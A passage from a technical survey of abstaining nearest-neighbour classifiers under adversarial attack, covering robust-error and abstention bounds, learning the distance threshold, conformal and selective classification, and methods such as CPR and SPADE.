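In the proof, each cone points at the centre of a ball instead of at a training point. Every point of a wrong-class ball is at least σ from the test point, so the centre is at least σ + τ/2 away. To get within τ of any training point in the ball, the adversary must come within 3τ/2 of the centre. One cone per ball is therefore enough, however many training points the ball contains, so N replaces m.

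For one random line, the bound is N · (1.5τ / (σ + τ/2))^(n₂ − 1) + η. At σ = τ the fraction equals 1 and the bound is uninformative. At σ = 1.1τ the fraction is 0.9375, and with 4,000 balls in 512 dimensions the first term is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. Making σ slightly larger than τ therefore makes the cones' contribution negligible. The main concern is then η, which includes every test point that looks like the deleted data.

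Deleting training points makes the classifier refuse more inputs, because each point had let it answer anywhere in a ball around that point. Mislabelled data can cause many such refusals. If a tight cluster is narrower than σ and contains one mislabelled training point, every other point in the cluster lies within σ of it, so the algorithm deletes the whole cluster. The classifier then refuses clean inputs of that kind unless other training points are nearby.

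### Where the bounds fail

The bound on robust error grows in proportion to the number of training points m, although more data normally helps a classifier, because every training point is a target for attacks on the other classes. If m is exponential in n₂ − n₃, the balls can surround a test point completely. Every ray from F(x) then hits one of them, and the adversary wins whenever the balls belong to a wrong class. At τ/r = 0.9 in 512 dimensions, this would take more than 10²⁴ training points, so it is not a practical concern at that ratio. Balcan and colleagues suggest keeping only a random subsample if the training set becomes that large. They add that nearest neighbours is then no longer the best algorithm, and that one could instead estimate the density of each class in each part of the space.

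Relying on a single training point is also risky for classifiers that always answer. In *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017) study classifiers that label an input by a vote of its k nearest training points, against an adversary who can move the input a limited distance in any direction. According to *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality neighborhood* (2020), their analysis implies no robustness for fixed k as the training set grows. To approach the robustness of the best possible classifier, k must be of the order of √(d m log m) for m training points in d dimensions. Ignoring the constant factor, that is about 16,600 neighbours for 50,000 training points in 512 dimensions, more than three times the number of training images in each CIFAR-10 class. In the random-subspace model,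 a classifier that can abstain needs only one neighbour.

When τ/r is close to 1, the bound cannot guarantee a low error at ordinary sample sizes. At a ratio of 0.99, the cone around one wrong-class point contains about one line in 740. With 50,000 such points all at distance r, a random line would pass within τ of 68 of them on average. In real data, most wrong-class points are further away than the nearest one, so the true error may be much lower than the bound. On CIFAR-10 features, with one random line, Balcan and colleagues measured robust errors between 1.2% and 60.5%, depending on the settings. The bound implies that nearly all of this error comes from test points for which τ/r is above roughly 0.97.

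### How often the classifier refuses clean inputs

A classifier that always abstains has zero robust error, so low robust error is of little use unless the clean abstention rate is also limited. The bound on robust error required no assumption about the data distribution, but a bound on the clean abstention rate requires one, because if the data are scattered thinly enough, no algorithm can have a training point near every clean input.

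The first condition of Balcan and colleagues concerns clusters. Suppose that N balls of radius τ/2, which may overlap, cover at least a share 1 − δ of the clean data in feature space, and that each ball has probability at least β. If the training points are independent draws from the same distribution, and

m ≥ (1/β) ln(N/γ),

then with probability at least 1 − γ the classifier refuses at most a share δ of clean inputs.

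In the proof, a single training point falls outside a given ball with probability at most 1 − β, so all m fall outside it with probability at most (1 − β)^m ≤ e^(−βm). The probability that at least one of the N balls is empty is therefore at most N e^(−βm), which the condition on m makes at most γ. Any two points in a ball of radius τ/2 are at most τ apart, so if every ball contains a training point, every clean input in a ball has a training point within τ.

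With 1,000 balls of probability 1/1,000 each and γ = 0.05, the condition requires about 9,900 training points. This condition is close to the best possible for hitting every ball, since hitting 1,000 disjoint balls takes about 7,500 random draws on average (the coupon-collector problem). A defender who can accept some empty balls needs far fewer points. With 3,000 training points, the empty balls contain about 5% of the data on average.

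The theorem limits how often the classifier refuses to answer, but not how often it answers wrongly. At a clean input with r greater than τ, however, every training point within distance τ belongs to the right class, so any answer the classifier gives there is correct.

n₂ does not appear in this condition, which is an improvement on the 2020 version, where each ball needed a probability of the order of (n₂ log m)/m. For 512 dimensions and 50,000 training points, that is about 0.11, ignoring a constant factor, so only about nine separate balls could have that much probability each. The later proof fixes the N balls before drawing the training points and needs only β ≥ ln(N/γ)/m, or about 0.0002 for 1,000 balls. This matters because the robust-error bounds require a large n₂.

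### Doubling dimension

Real features may lie along curved, continuous surfaces in feature space rather than in separate clusters, for example because a photograph changes smoothly as the camera turns. Balcan and colleagues cover this case with the doubling dimension, which measures how quickly the amount of data around a point grows with distance. A distribution has doubling dimension d if doubling the radius of any ball centred on a point of the data multiplies the probability inside it by at most 2^d. Data spread evenly along a straight segment have d = 1, and over a flat square d = 2, whatever the dimension of the surrounding space.

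Let Δ be the diameter of the data, the largest distance between two clean feature vectors. If

m ≥ (2Δ/τ)^d · ( d ln(4Δ/τ) + ln(1/γ) ),

then with probability at least 1 − γ every clean input has a training point within τ, so the classifier refuses none of them.

This theorem follows from the covering condition. A ball of radius Δ around any data point contains all the data. Each halving of the radius divides the probability by at most 2^d, so a ball of radius τ/2 has probability at least β = (τ/2Δ)^d. To bound N, we place balls of radius τ/2 one at a time, each centred on a data point that no earlier ball covers, until all the data is covered. The centres are at least τ/2 apart, so balls of radius τ/4 around them do not overlap. Each of these smaller balls has probability at least (τ/4Δ)^d, and the total cannot exceed 1, so the procedure stops after at most (4Δ/τ)^d balls. Putting these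 values of β and N into the covering condition gives the formula.

Dimension has a severe effect on the sample size. For Δ/τ = 4 and γ = 0.05:

| Doubling dimension d | Sufficient number of training points |
|---|---|
| 3 | about 5,800 |
| 4 | about 58,000 |
| 5 | about 550,000 |
| 10 | about 3 × 10¹⁰ |

The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would be enough for d = 3 but not quite for d = 4. A smaller threshold also requires more images. Halving τ at d = 3 raises the number needed from 5,800 to about 55,000.

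These numbers are sufficient but often far larger than necessary, because the theorem covers the worst distribution with a given d and rules out every refusal. If the data fill a ten-dimensional ball of diameter 4τ evenly, which gives d = 10, and the defender accepts refusals on 5% of clean inputs, a rough calculation gives 10,000 training points as enough, rather than 30 billion. The number needed still grows exponentially with d, but a data set with fewer examples than the table lists may be large enough.

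### Many dimensions around the data, few within it

The robust error is small when n₂ − n₃ is large, so feature space should have many dimensions. But refusals are rare when training points lie close to every clean input, which is feasible only if the data have few dimensions. Both conditions can hold if the data occupy a small, low-dimensional part of a high-dimensional feature space. A random line then has many directions in which it can miss the data, while the training points still cover the data densely.

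If the features filled all 512 dimensions, no threshold could be large enough for the classifier to answer clean inputs and small enough to exclude the adversary, unless the classes lay far apart compared with their own width. Balcan and colleagues use the fact that, for m smoothly spread training points in n₂ dimensions, the typical distance to the nearest one shrinks in proportion to m^(−1/n₂). With 50,000 points in 512 dimensions, this factor is 0.979, so the whole training set brings the nearest neighbour only about 2% closer than a single point would. The bound for one random line requires τ to be at least 2% below r. For data of dimension 3, the factor is 0.027, and the nearest training point is about 37 times closer than a single point would be.

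Sample size is the tighter limit in practice. With Δ/τ = 4, one random line and r at its maximum of Δ, the two theorems remain compatible in theory up to a doubling dimension of about 337, but at that dimension the training set would need about 10³⁰⁷ points.

Classifiers without a threshold also seem to do better on data of low intrinsic dimension, meaning the dimension of the data themselves. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri cite earlier experiments in which attacks on nearest-neighbour classifiers became more effective as intrinsic dimension rose. The reason is different from the one for classifiers with a threshold, because those attackers make small changes in directions of their choice.

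Balcan and colleagues give an example in which both guarantees hold. The data are spread evenly over n₂ balls of radius τ/2, with τ below 1/3. Each ball is centred at distance 1 from the origin along a different coordinate axis and belongs to a single class. The centres are √2 apart, so points in different balls are more than 1 apart, and r exceeds 1. With n₂ = 512 and γ = 0.05, the covering condition requires 512 · ln(512/0.05), or about 4,700, training points. With that many, there is at least a 95% probability that the classifier answers every clean input. Against an attack along one random line, its robust error is at most 4,700 · (1/3)⁵¹¹, which is below 10⁻²⁴⁰.

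The balls in this example are 512-dimensional, so the doubling dimension is about 512 and the doubling theorem would require an impractically large number of training points. The covering condition still holds because it depends only on how the data are arranged at the scale of τ, where they form 512 small clumps. The defence therefore needs data that are simple at the scale of the threshold, but they can be complex at finer scales.

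The example also shows how sharply refusals can depend on the threshold. In 512 dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies near its surface, and two random points in a ball of radius τ/2 are almost always about 0.71τ apart. If the defender lowers the threshold to 0.75τ and leaves the balls unchanged, the classifier still answers almost every clean input, but at 0.65τ it refuses more than 99% of them. A defender who guesses the threshold could easily set it too low and refuse most clean inputs, which is one reason to choose it from data.

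## Choosing the threshold from data, with guarantees

As the threshold τ grows, the robust error never falls and the clean abstention rate never rises. Balcan and colleagues prove this by comparing two thresholds, say 2 and 3. If an adversary obtains a wrong label at some point e when τ = 2, the classifier still answers at e when τ = 3, and it gives the same wrong label because the nearest training point is the same. Similarly, the classifier answers every clean input at τ = 3 that it answers at τ = 2.

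Both results assume a fixed outlier-removal distance σ. If a defender raises both σ and τ, the larger σ deletes more training points, so robust error may fall while refusals increase.

### A refusal budget

The simplest way to choose τ is to set a limit on the share of clean inputs refused and take the smallest threshold that respects it. Raising the threshold further cannot lower the robust error. Suppose the limit is 5% and the defender has 10,000 held-out clean inputs. They compute the distance from each input to its nearest training point, sort the distances, and set τ just above the 9,500th smallest. The classifier then answers 9,500 of these inputs and refuses 500. This method requires no labels for the held-out inputs and no simulated attacks.

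Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, describe the same calculation for classifiers that abstain when their confidence is low. They call it coverage calibration, where coverage is the share of inputs the classifier answers. A user can fix the coverage and minimise errors among the answers, as here, or fix an acceptable error rate and maximise coverage.

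The refusal budget holds more closely on new data when the sample is larger. With 10,000 independent held-out inputs, the true refusal rate at the chosen threshold lies between about 4.6% and 5.4% with 95% probability. With 100 inputs and the threshold set at the 95th smallest distance, the range is about 2% to 11%. If many of the distances are nearly equal, a threshold slightly below the calculated one can refuse far more than 5% of inputs, because the classifier then refuses all the inputs at those distances.

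More fundamentally, the budget does not account for the robust error. Suppose two data sets have the same distances between clean inputs and their nearest training points, but the separation r is 10τ in the first and 1.01τ in the second. The procedure gives both the same threshold, although the classifier for the second is far easier to attack.

### The robust Chow objective

Balcan and colleagues therefore combine the two rates. Write E(τ) for the robust error and Q(τ) for the clean abstention rate. The robust Chow objective is

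l(τ) = E(τ) + c · Q(τ),

and the defender looks for the τ that makes it smallest. It is an adversarial version of Chow's rule, with robust error in place of ordinary error. The abstention cost c is the price of one clean refusal, measured against one robust error. At c = 0.5, two clean refusals cost as much as one robust error, so it is worth accepting one more percentage point of refusals if that lowers the robust error by more than half a point.

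Balcan and colleagues illustrate c = 0.5 with a defender who would accept a one-point rise in refusals for a two-point drop in error. At c = 0.5 that trade lowers the objective by a wide margin, and it would break even only at c = 2.

Refusing every input gives a loss of c, so a threshold with a loss above c is worse than having no classifier. Unlike in Chow's original problem, one input can incur both the penalty for refusing and the penalty for a wrong label, for a total loss of 1 + c. This happens when the classifier refuses the clean input but mislabels it after an adversary moves it close to a training point of another class.

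For a single test set, the minimum is easy to find if the defender can compute E(τ). The clean abstention rate changes only at the test points' nearest-neighbour distances, and between two such distances a larger τ can only add robust error. The defender therefore needs to try only zero and those distances, which number at most 1,000 for 1,000 test points. The defender can estimate E(τ) by drawing random subspaces and calculating whether an adversary with each subspace could win at each test point.

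### Learning a threshold over many batches

A threshold that suits one test set may not suit the next, particularly if the data come from several related tasks. Balcan and colleagues study a defender who receives T batches of b test points in turn and wants one threshold that works well for all of them. In each round t,

1. the learner chooses a threshold τₜ between 0 and a maximum τmax;
2. a new batch of clean test points arrives;
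3. the learner pays lₜ(τₜ), the robust Chow objective for that batch, and then sees the whole curve lₜ(τ).

In these rounds, the learner works out from clean points what a random-subspace adversary could have done, without any real attack taking place. The measure of success is regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed threshold in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the learner's average loss per round approaches that of the best fixed threshold.

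The abstention rate makes this difficult because it is a step function. Each time τ passes the nearest-neighbour distance of a test point, Q(τ) drops by 1/b, so two almost identical thresholds can have quite different losses.

In the worst case, jumps in the loss make learning impossible. Suppose the loss in each round is 0 on one side of a jump and 1 on the other, and a coin toss decides which side is which. Let each new jump fall in the middle of the range where all earlier losses were 0. Every learner then has an average loss of 1/2 per round, but some threshold in the shrinking range has loss 0 in every round, so the expected regret over T rounds is T/2.

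This example works only if the jumps crowd into an ever smaller interval. Dispersion, a condition introduced by Balcan, Dick and Vitercik in 2018, rules out such crowding. A sequence of loss functions is (w, k)-dispersed if no interval of width w contains jumps from more than k of the functions. Between jumps, each function must also have a Lipschitz constant of at most L.

The exponential forecaster is a simple method that works well for dispersed losses. It starts by giving every threshold in [0, τmax] the same weight. In each round, it draws τₜ with probability proportional to the weights, observes the loss curve, and multiplies the weight of every threshold by e^(λu). The value u is that threshold's performance in the round on a scale from 0 to 1, and the step size λ controls how fast the method learns. For the robust Chow objective, one can take u = 1 − l/(1 + c).

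If λ = 0.037 and one threshold performs better than another by an average of 0.02 per round, then after 1,000 rounds the forecaster is about twice as likely to draw the better threshold as the other, and after 10,000 about 1,600 times as likely. Because it keeps drawing at random, it never becomes fixed on a threshold that happened to do well on a few unlucky batches.

### The regret bound and its proof

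Balcan and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the forecaster's expected regret is at most a constant times

√( n₂ · T · log(κ · m · b · τmax · T / δ) ).

As before, n₂ is the dimension of feature space and m the number of training points. T is the number of rounds, b the number of test points in each batch, τmax the largest threshold allowed, and δ the permitted probability of failure. κ is an upper limit on the density of the clean data in feature space. (In the bound for non-uniform attacks, the same letter stood for the density of the adversary's subspaces.)

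The proof shows that the losses are dispersed and then applies a known bound for the forecaster:

1. *The robust error has no jumps.* Raising the threshold from τ to τ + dτ helps the adversary against a given training point only if the random subspace passes that point at a distance between the two values. The chance of this is at most proportional to τ^(n₂−n₃−1) dτ / r^(n₂−n₃). Adding up over the training points gives a slope limit L proportional to m · τmax^(n₂−n₃−1) / r^(n₂−n₃).
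2. *The jumps in the abstention rate spread out.* A test point causes a jump between τ and τ + w only if some training point lies in a thin spherical shell of thickness w around it. Limited density means that the shell contains little probability, so one batch causes on average at most a constant times κ · b · m · w · τmax^(n₂−1) jumps in the interval.
3. *This holds for all intervals at once.* A standard argument about intervals on a line shows that, with high probability, k is at most T times this average plus a term of order √(T log(b/δ)).
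4. *The forecaster's regret is small for dispersed losses.* It is at most of the order of √(T log(τmax/w)) + k + TLw. The first term is the price of finding an interval of width w around the best threshold. In up to k rounds, a jump inside that interval can cost the learner up to 1. In the other rounds, thresholds in the interval differ in loss by at most Lw.
5. *Choose w.* With w = 1/(κ · b · m · τmax^(n₂−1) · √T), the average number of jumps in step 3, added up over all the rounds, is of order √T. The logarithm in the first term then gives the stated bound.

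The factor n₂ under the root appears only in the proof's last simplification. The préceding expression is √(T log(κ · m · b · τmax^n₂ · T/δ)), where n₂ is an exponent inside the logarithm. If the logarithm is 30 in both versions, the hidden constant is 1 and n₂ = 512, the average regret per round falls below 0.1 after 3,000 rounds in the earlier, sharper version, but only after about 1.5 million in the stated one. These numbers compare the two formulas and do not predict how long learning would take, because the proof treats n₂ and n₃ as constants and hides factors that depend on them.

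A second theorem covers the more practical case where the learner estimates the robust error from s random subspaces. The estimate is a step function because each simulated attack on a test point starts to succeed at a particular threshold. These thresholds also spread out because the subspaces are random, and the bound becomes √(n₂ · T · log(κ · m · s · b · τmax · T/δ)) up to a constant. Using 1,000 subspaces instead of one adds only about 7 to the logarithm.

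The first version of the paper also converts the regret bound into a guarantee for new data. The defender runs the forecaster on T held-out batches and picks one of the thresholds τ₁, …, τ_T at random. The expected objective of this choice exceeds that of the best threshold by at most the regret divided by T, which is of order √(n₂/T) times the square root of a similar logarithm. This guarantee requires all the batches to come from the same distribution as the new data, whereas the regret bound lets the distribution change from batch to batch, provided that each distribution has limited density.

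### How far the assumptions hold

The assumption of limited density fits this defence poorly. The distance threshold works best if the clean features occupy a low-dimensional part of feature space, but data on a curve or surface have infinite density in the surrounding n₂ dimensions, so no finite κ exists. The idea of the proof still works if one measures density along the surface, because the argument about shells only needs nearest-neighbour distances to be spread out. Neural collapse is a harder case because, if a class shrinks towards a single point, many test points have almost the same nearest-neighbour distance and the jumps do cluster.

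The theorem also requires τmax to be far below r, where r is here the smallest distance between points of different classes. In a high-dimensional feature space, this leaves little to learn. With 50,000 training points, n₂ = 512, one random line and τmax = r/2, the bound on robust error is about 10⁻¹⁴⁹ at every permitted threshold. The objective is then practically c · Q(τ), so the defender can just choose τmax. The trade-off between robust error and abstention starts when τ approaches r for some test points, which the theorem doesn't cover. Low regret is also of little use if every threshold up to τmax refuses most clean inputs, because regret compares the learner only with thresholds in that range.

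Finally, the learner must see the loss at every threshold after each round, which requires correct labels and a simulation of the attack at each threshold. A deployed system might learn only the loss at the threshold it chose, and Balcan and colleagues leave that setting open. They also leave open how best to tune τ and σ together, although the first version of the paper outlines an extension to both parameters.

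### An example with an exact answer

In two dimensions, the trade-off is visible even at small thresholds. Balcan and colleagues consider two classes whose features lie on two segments of the same straight line. Each segment has length D, and the gap between them is r. The training set has m points per class, spread at random along the segments. The adversary moves a test point along one random direction in the plane.

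A clean input needs a training point of its own class within τ. Averaging over its position on the segment gives, for τ up to D/2,

Q(τ) = [ 2(1 − τ/D)^(m+1) + (m − 1)(1 − 2τ/D)^(m+1) ] / (m + 1).

The first term comes from inputs near the ends of a segment, which have training points on only one side. To cause a robust error, the adversary has to pass within τ of the nearest point of the other class. If D and τ are small compared with r, the paper's formula for the robust error is approximately τ/(πr).

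That formula covers only a ray, but the random-subspace adversary can use the whole line, which doubles the chance to 2τ/(πr). The table shows the best thresholds under both formulas for D = 1, r = 10 and c = 0.5.

| | 10 training points per class | 100 training points per class |
|---|---|---|
| Best τ for a ray | 0.29 | 0.041 |
| Best τ for a whole line | 0.25 | 0.037 |
| Robust error at that τ, whole line | 1.6% | 0.24% |
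| Clean abstention rate at that τ, whole line | 0.8% | 0.08% |

A defender with more data should use a much smaller threshold, because the training points are closer together and small balls already cover the segments. An old threshold can perform badly when the amount of data changes. With only 10 points per class and τ = 0.037, the classifier abstains on about 47% of clean inputs. With 100 points per class and τ = 0.25, it abstains on almost none, but the total cost is nearly six times the minimum.

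In general, the best threshold is of the order of D · log(πcrm/D)/m. The exact value for a whole line is about half of this expression in both columns of the table. If refusals are penalised lightly enough, the best threshold is zero and the defender should refuse everything. Balcan and colleagues put the cut-off for this case at πcr/D = 1/m, but the derivative in their proof, 1/(πr) − 2cm/D at τ = 0, changes sign at πcr/D = 1/(2m). Correcting the robust error for a whole line changes the derivative to 2/(πr) − 2cm/D, which moves the cut-off back to 1/m. With D = 1, r = 10 and 100 points per class, c would have to be below about 0.0003 for refusing everything to be best.

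### Guarantees that hold only without an attack

Other methods choose when to abstain with far weaker assumptions about the data, but they need test inputs to come from the same source as the data used to set the threshold. One of them is in the appendix of Balcan and colleagues' paper. It gives every training point its own threshold:

1. Draw a reference set A and a larger, independent set B.
2. For each point in A, measure the distance to the nearest point in B that belongs to another class. That distance is the point's threshold.
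3. For a new input, find the nearest point in A. Return its label if the input lies within that point's threshold, and otherwise abstain.

If the reference set A has m_A points and B has m_A/(εδ) points, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of A, the classifier gives a wrong answer with probability at most ε. The result makes no assumption about the shape or dimension of the data, but B must be very large. For ε = δ = 0.05, a reference set of 1,000 points requires 400,000 points in B.

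The proof treats the new input as a random pick from a pool containing it and the points of B. The new input can cause an error involving a given point of A only if it is the closest to that point among all those in the pool with a different label from it. This has probability at most 1/(m_B + 1), where m_B is the size of B. Adding up over 1,000 reference points gives an average error of at most 0.25%. Most of the data is needed to turn this average into a statement about 95% of all possible reference sets. A defender who accepts an average error of 5% needs only about 20,000 points in B.

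The first step of the proof fails under attack because the adversary deliberately places the input inside the ball around a point of the wrong class, so the input is no longer interchangeable with the points of B. The individual thresholds are also risky against a random line because each one extends to the nearest known point of another class. Test points of that class may therefore have τ/r close to 1, where the bound on robust error is uninformative.

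A second method limits the error rate on the inputs the classifier answers. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) traces this approach, called selective classification, to El-Yaniv and Wiener's 2010 work on the trade-off between coverage and accuracy. Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to deep networks in 2017. The user sets an acceptable error rate, and the method searches held-out data for a confidence threshold that keeps the true error below that rate with high probability. For example, if a classifier answers 6,000 held-out inputs at a threshold fixed in advance and gets 60 wrong, its true error rate on answered inputs is below about 1.24% with 95% confidence. This calculation assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out data. Attackers choose inputs on which the classifier is confident and wrong,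 and held-out natural inputs may include hardly any of these.

Conformal prediction, a third method, returns a set of labels instead of a single one. It scores how strange an input would be if it had a given label, for example by the distance to the nearest training point with that label. Suppose we tentatively label a new input "cat" and its score is the 30th highest of 1,000. The p-value of "cat" is then 0.03. The prediction set contains every label whose p-value exceeds a chosen level ε. In the exact version, which breaks ties at random, the set misses the true label with probability exactly ε.

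Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, turn this into a two-class classifier that answers only when the set contains exactly one label. They call abstention novelty rejection when the set is empty, because the input resembles neither class, and ambiguity rejection when the set contains both labels, because the method cannot tell the classes apart. The distance threshold τ performs only novelty rejection.

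The error rate among accepted answers generally differs from ε. An empty set is always wrong and a set with both labels is always right, so the accepted answers have an error rate of (ε − P₀)/P₁, where P₀ is the probability of an empty set and P₁ is the probability of a single label. If ε = 5%, P₀ = 1% and P₁ = 50%, the error rate is 8%. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues point out that earlier papers used incorrect or approximate formulas for this rate. If the user calibrates the method once on a finite sample, the guarantee also needs a second parameter for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative.

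These results hold for any distribution, but they require the examples to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the examples is equally probable. An attack violates this because the attacked input is not produced in the same way as the other examples. An adversary who moves the features of a cat next to a training point labelled "dog" gives "dog" a high p-value and "cat" a low one. The method then returns the single label "dog" and accepts it.

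The refusal budget also assumes that held-out data resemble future data, but this assumption is reasonable because the budget concerns only clean inputs, so an attack does not invalidate it. The limit on robust error needs a different basis, and Balcan and colleagues derive it from the geometry of random subspaces.

### Refusals that an attacker forces

The robust Chow objective penalises refusals on clean inputs but not those that an attacker provokes. An attacker who wants to stop a service may be satisfied with refusals. The random-subspace adversary can always force them at any finite threshold, because every line eventually leaves the balls around the training points.

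Suppose a forced refusal costs f, between 0 and 1. An attacked input then costs 1 if the adversary can obtain a wrong label and f otherwise, so the objective becomes

f + (1 − f) · E(τ) + c · Q(τ).

Among finite thresholds, this has the same minimum as the robust Chow objective with c/(1 − f) in place of c. At c = f = 0.5, for instance, the defender should choose τ as if one clean refusal were as bad as one robust error. The constant f matters when comparing abstention with never abstaining. If a classifier that always answers has a robust error of one half, abstaining cannot lower the objective once f reaches one half. If its robust error is near 100%, as for a linear classifier against a full line, abstaining can lower the objective at any f below 1.

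An adversary with unlimited movement forces refusals at every threshold, so this calculation cannot distinguish a classifier that refuses only large changes from one that refuses tiny ones. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) makes that distinction for attackers who may change an input by at most ε. One of its examples is CCAT, a method that trains a network to have low confidence on attacked images. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, CCAT refused only 1.82% of clean test images. When the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, its robust accuracy was 75.5%, counting refusals of attacked images as successes. But for 99.3% of the test images, it refused some version in which no pixel had changed by more than 0.02, or about five grey levels.

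Chen and colleagues let the loss for a refusal depend on the size of the change to the input, and this loss never increases as the change gets larger. In the simplest version, refusing a change of up to α₀ε has a loss of 1, the same as a wrong answer, and refusing a larger change has a loss of 0. In another version, the loss falls gradually from 1 at no change to 0 at ε. The total robust loss is the average, over test inputs, of the largest loss the attacker can cause.

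They prove that abstaining can reduce this loss. The new classifier follows one that always answers, except that it refuses every input within δε of the decision boundary, where δ is here between 0 and 1. Suppose the original classifier labels all clean inputs correctly, each clean input lies at least 0.75ε from the boundary, and δ = 0.25. To obtain a wrong label, the attacker must cross the boundary and continue for another 0.25ε, a total of at least ε. To obtain a refusal, the attacker must move the input by at least 0.5ε. The new classifier therefore still answers correctly after any change smaller than 0.5ε, and larger changes up to ε can at most make it refuse. Without abstention, the attacker can obtain a wrong label for every input between 0.75ε and ε from the boundary.

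This policy of refusing near the boundary fails against the random-subspace adversary, but it can work here because the attacker's movement is limited. Whether to refuse near a boundary or far from the data therefore depends on how far the attacker can move.

To apply the idea to a neural network, Chen and colleagues run a small attack on every input and refuse the input if the attack changes the network's label. The method, called CPR, needs a network that is already fairly robust, such as one trained with TRADES, a common way of training on attacked images. The table gives the total robust loss when only refusals of clean inputs count towards the loss, and when refusals of inputs changed by up to 0.05ε count too. The limit ε is 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

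| Method | MNIST, clean refusals only | MNIST, up to 0.05ε | CIFAR-10, clean refusals only | CIFAR-10, up to 0.05ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAT | 0.168 | 0.926 | 0.723 | 1.000 |
| TRADES with a confidence threshold | 0.060 | 0.061 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| TRADES with CPR | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.429 | 0.429 |

On CIFAR-10, 0.05ε is 0.4 grey levels. Penalising the refusal of images changed this little raises CCAT's loss to its maximum and leaves the other two losses unchanged to three decimals. On MNIST, CPR does worse than the confidence threshold when the penalty for refusal falls as (1 − size/ε)². Its loss is 0.130 against 0.075, because it refuses many images with large changes that the network could have classified correctly. When the attacker's limit on CIFAR-10 doubles to 16/255, CPR's loss is at least 0.781 under every penalty, so it fails on most images.

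A nearest-neighbour rule with a distance threshold can do very badly by this measure. In the map built around whole-number points, with a random vector of length 100, an input change of 0.0001 moves the features by about 1. If τ is 1 and no other training point is nearby, the attacker can force a refusal with about 1/2,500 of the permitted change. When a feature map stretches distances this much, a rule that uses only the features cannot distinguish tiny input changes from large ones.

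A successor paper, *Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification* (Shah, Chaudhari and Manwani, 2024), considers how to train a classifier when forced refusals are penalised. It studies linear classifiers for two classes that refuse when the score is between −ρ and ρ. A wrong answer incurs a loss of 1 and a refusal incurs a loss of d, regardless of the size of the change that caused it. If ρ = 0.3 and the attacker can shift the score by 0.1, an input with a score of 0.35 on the correct side still incurs a loss of d, because the attacker can push the score down to 0.25. The input avoids this loss only if its score is above 0.4.

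Training programs cannot easily minimise such a loss directly, because it changes in jumps. They normally minimise a smooth or convex substitute, which is safe if the substitute is calibrated, meaning that nearly minimising it also nearly minimises the true loss. Shah and colleagues prove that no convex substitute is calibrated for this loss. They propose two non-convex ones and support them with numerical checks and tests on artificial data. This difficulty concerns training the classifier, so a defender who keeps the features fixed and only chooses τ needs no substitute. They can add a penalty for forced refusals and evaluate the loss at each candidate threshold.

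## The view that the features should be made smooth instead

The random-subspace model allows the feature map to stretch distances without limit. Other researchers treat that stretching as the fault to repair. Their remedy is to train a feature map that doesn't let a tiny change to a photograph move its features across the whole space.

The argument for smoothness is short. Let K be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of F, and let an attacker change an input by a Euclidean distance of at most ε. The features then move by at most Kε. To obtain a wrong label from a nearest-neighbour rule with threshold τ, the attacker must bring them within τ of a training point of another class, and the closest such point starts at distance r. If

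Kε < r − τ,

the attack fails. It fails in every direction, even if the attacker knows the whole system and aims straight at a training point. The condition contains no probability, no dimension and no number of training points.

Suppose the nearest training point of the right class is 0.2 away from F(x), the nearest point of any other class is at distance r = 1, and the threshold τ is 0.3. The attacker must move the features at least 0.7 to get a wrong label. Without a threshold, the nearest-neighbour rule is safe only for movements below 0.4, where the two classes become equally close, so abstention still helps when the features are smooth. Smoothness also limits forced refusals, which the random-subspace adversary can always cause. In this example, the attacker must move the features at least 0.1 to force one.

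### SPADE: a distance threshold for each class

Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples*, build a method called SPADE on this argument. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning inputs unlike the training data.) SPADE leaves the trained network as it is and lets the network's own last layer choose the label. The distances in feature space serve only to decide whether to trust that label:

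1. Scale every feature vector to length 1, so that no two are more than 2 apart.
2. For each training point of a class, measure the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour within the same class.
3. Keep only the large distances, those above some starting level, and fit a tail distribution to them.
4. For a new input, let the network name a class, and measure the distance from the input to its k-th nearest training point of that class.
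5. Abstain if this distance exceeds the class's cut-off u, the value that a share α of the fitted tail exceeds.

Atienza and colleagues write τ for the level α, which is a probability and not a distance. The tail distribution comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of rogue waves. The tails of very different distributions approach one family of curves, so a few parameters describe them. Here the share of tail distances below z is

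1 − (1 + ξ(z − a)/b)^(−1/ξ),

with location a, scale b and shape ξ. Fitting each class separately allows a loose class to have a larger cut-off than a tight one. The level α is not the clean abstention rate, because it refers to the tail alone. If a tenth of the distances lie above the starting level and α is 0.05, about 0.5% of clean inputs of that class should exceed the cut-off.

The theorem concerns an attack that starts from a training image x* of class c and makes the network name another class c′. Let g be a distance that separates points of the two classes with probability 1 − α. Then, with probability at least 1 − α, either SPADE refuses the attacked image x or the change to the image was at least

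ε ≥ (g − u)/K.

The proof needs only the triangle inequality:

1. If SPADE does not refuse x, some training point z of class c′ lies within u of F(x) in feature space.
2. F(x) lies within Kε of F(x*), because F stretches distances by at most K.
3. So z lies within Kε + u of F(x*).
4. But z and x* belong to different classes, so they are at least g apart, except with probability α.
5. Therefore Kε + u ≥ g.

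This is the opening argument again, with cut-offs estimated from data. The cut-off has to be the one for c′, the class the network names, although the printed formula uses the one for the true class c. Step 4 also needs care, because the guarantee holds only if g describes the closest pairs of points. Atienza and colleagues describe g as coming from the minimum distance between the classes, but their formula gives the probability for a random pair, and an attacker doesn't pick pairs at random. If 5% of pairs were closer than g and class c′ had 5,000 training points, an average starting image would have 250 of those points closer than g.

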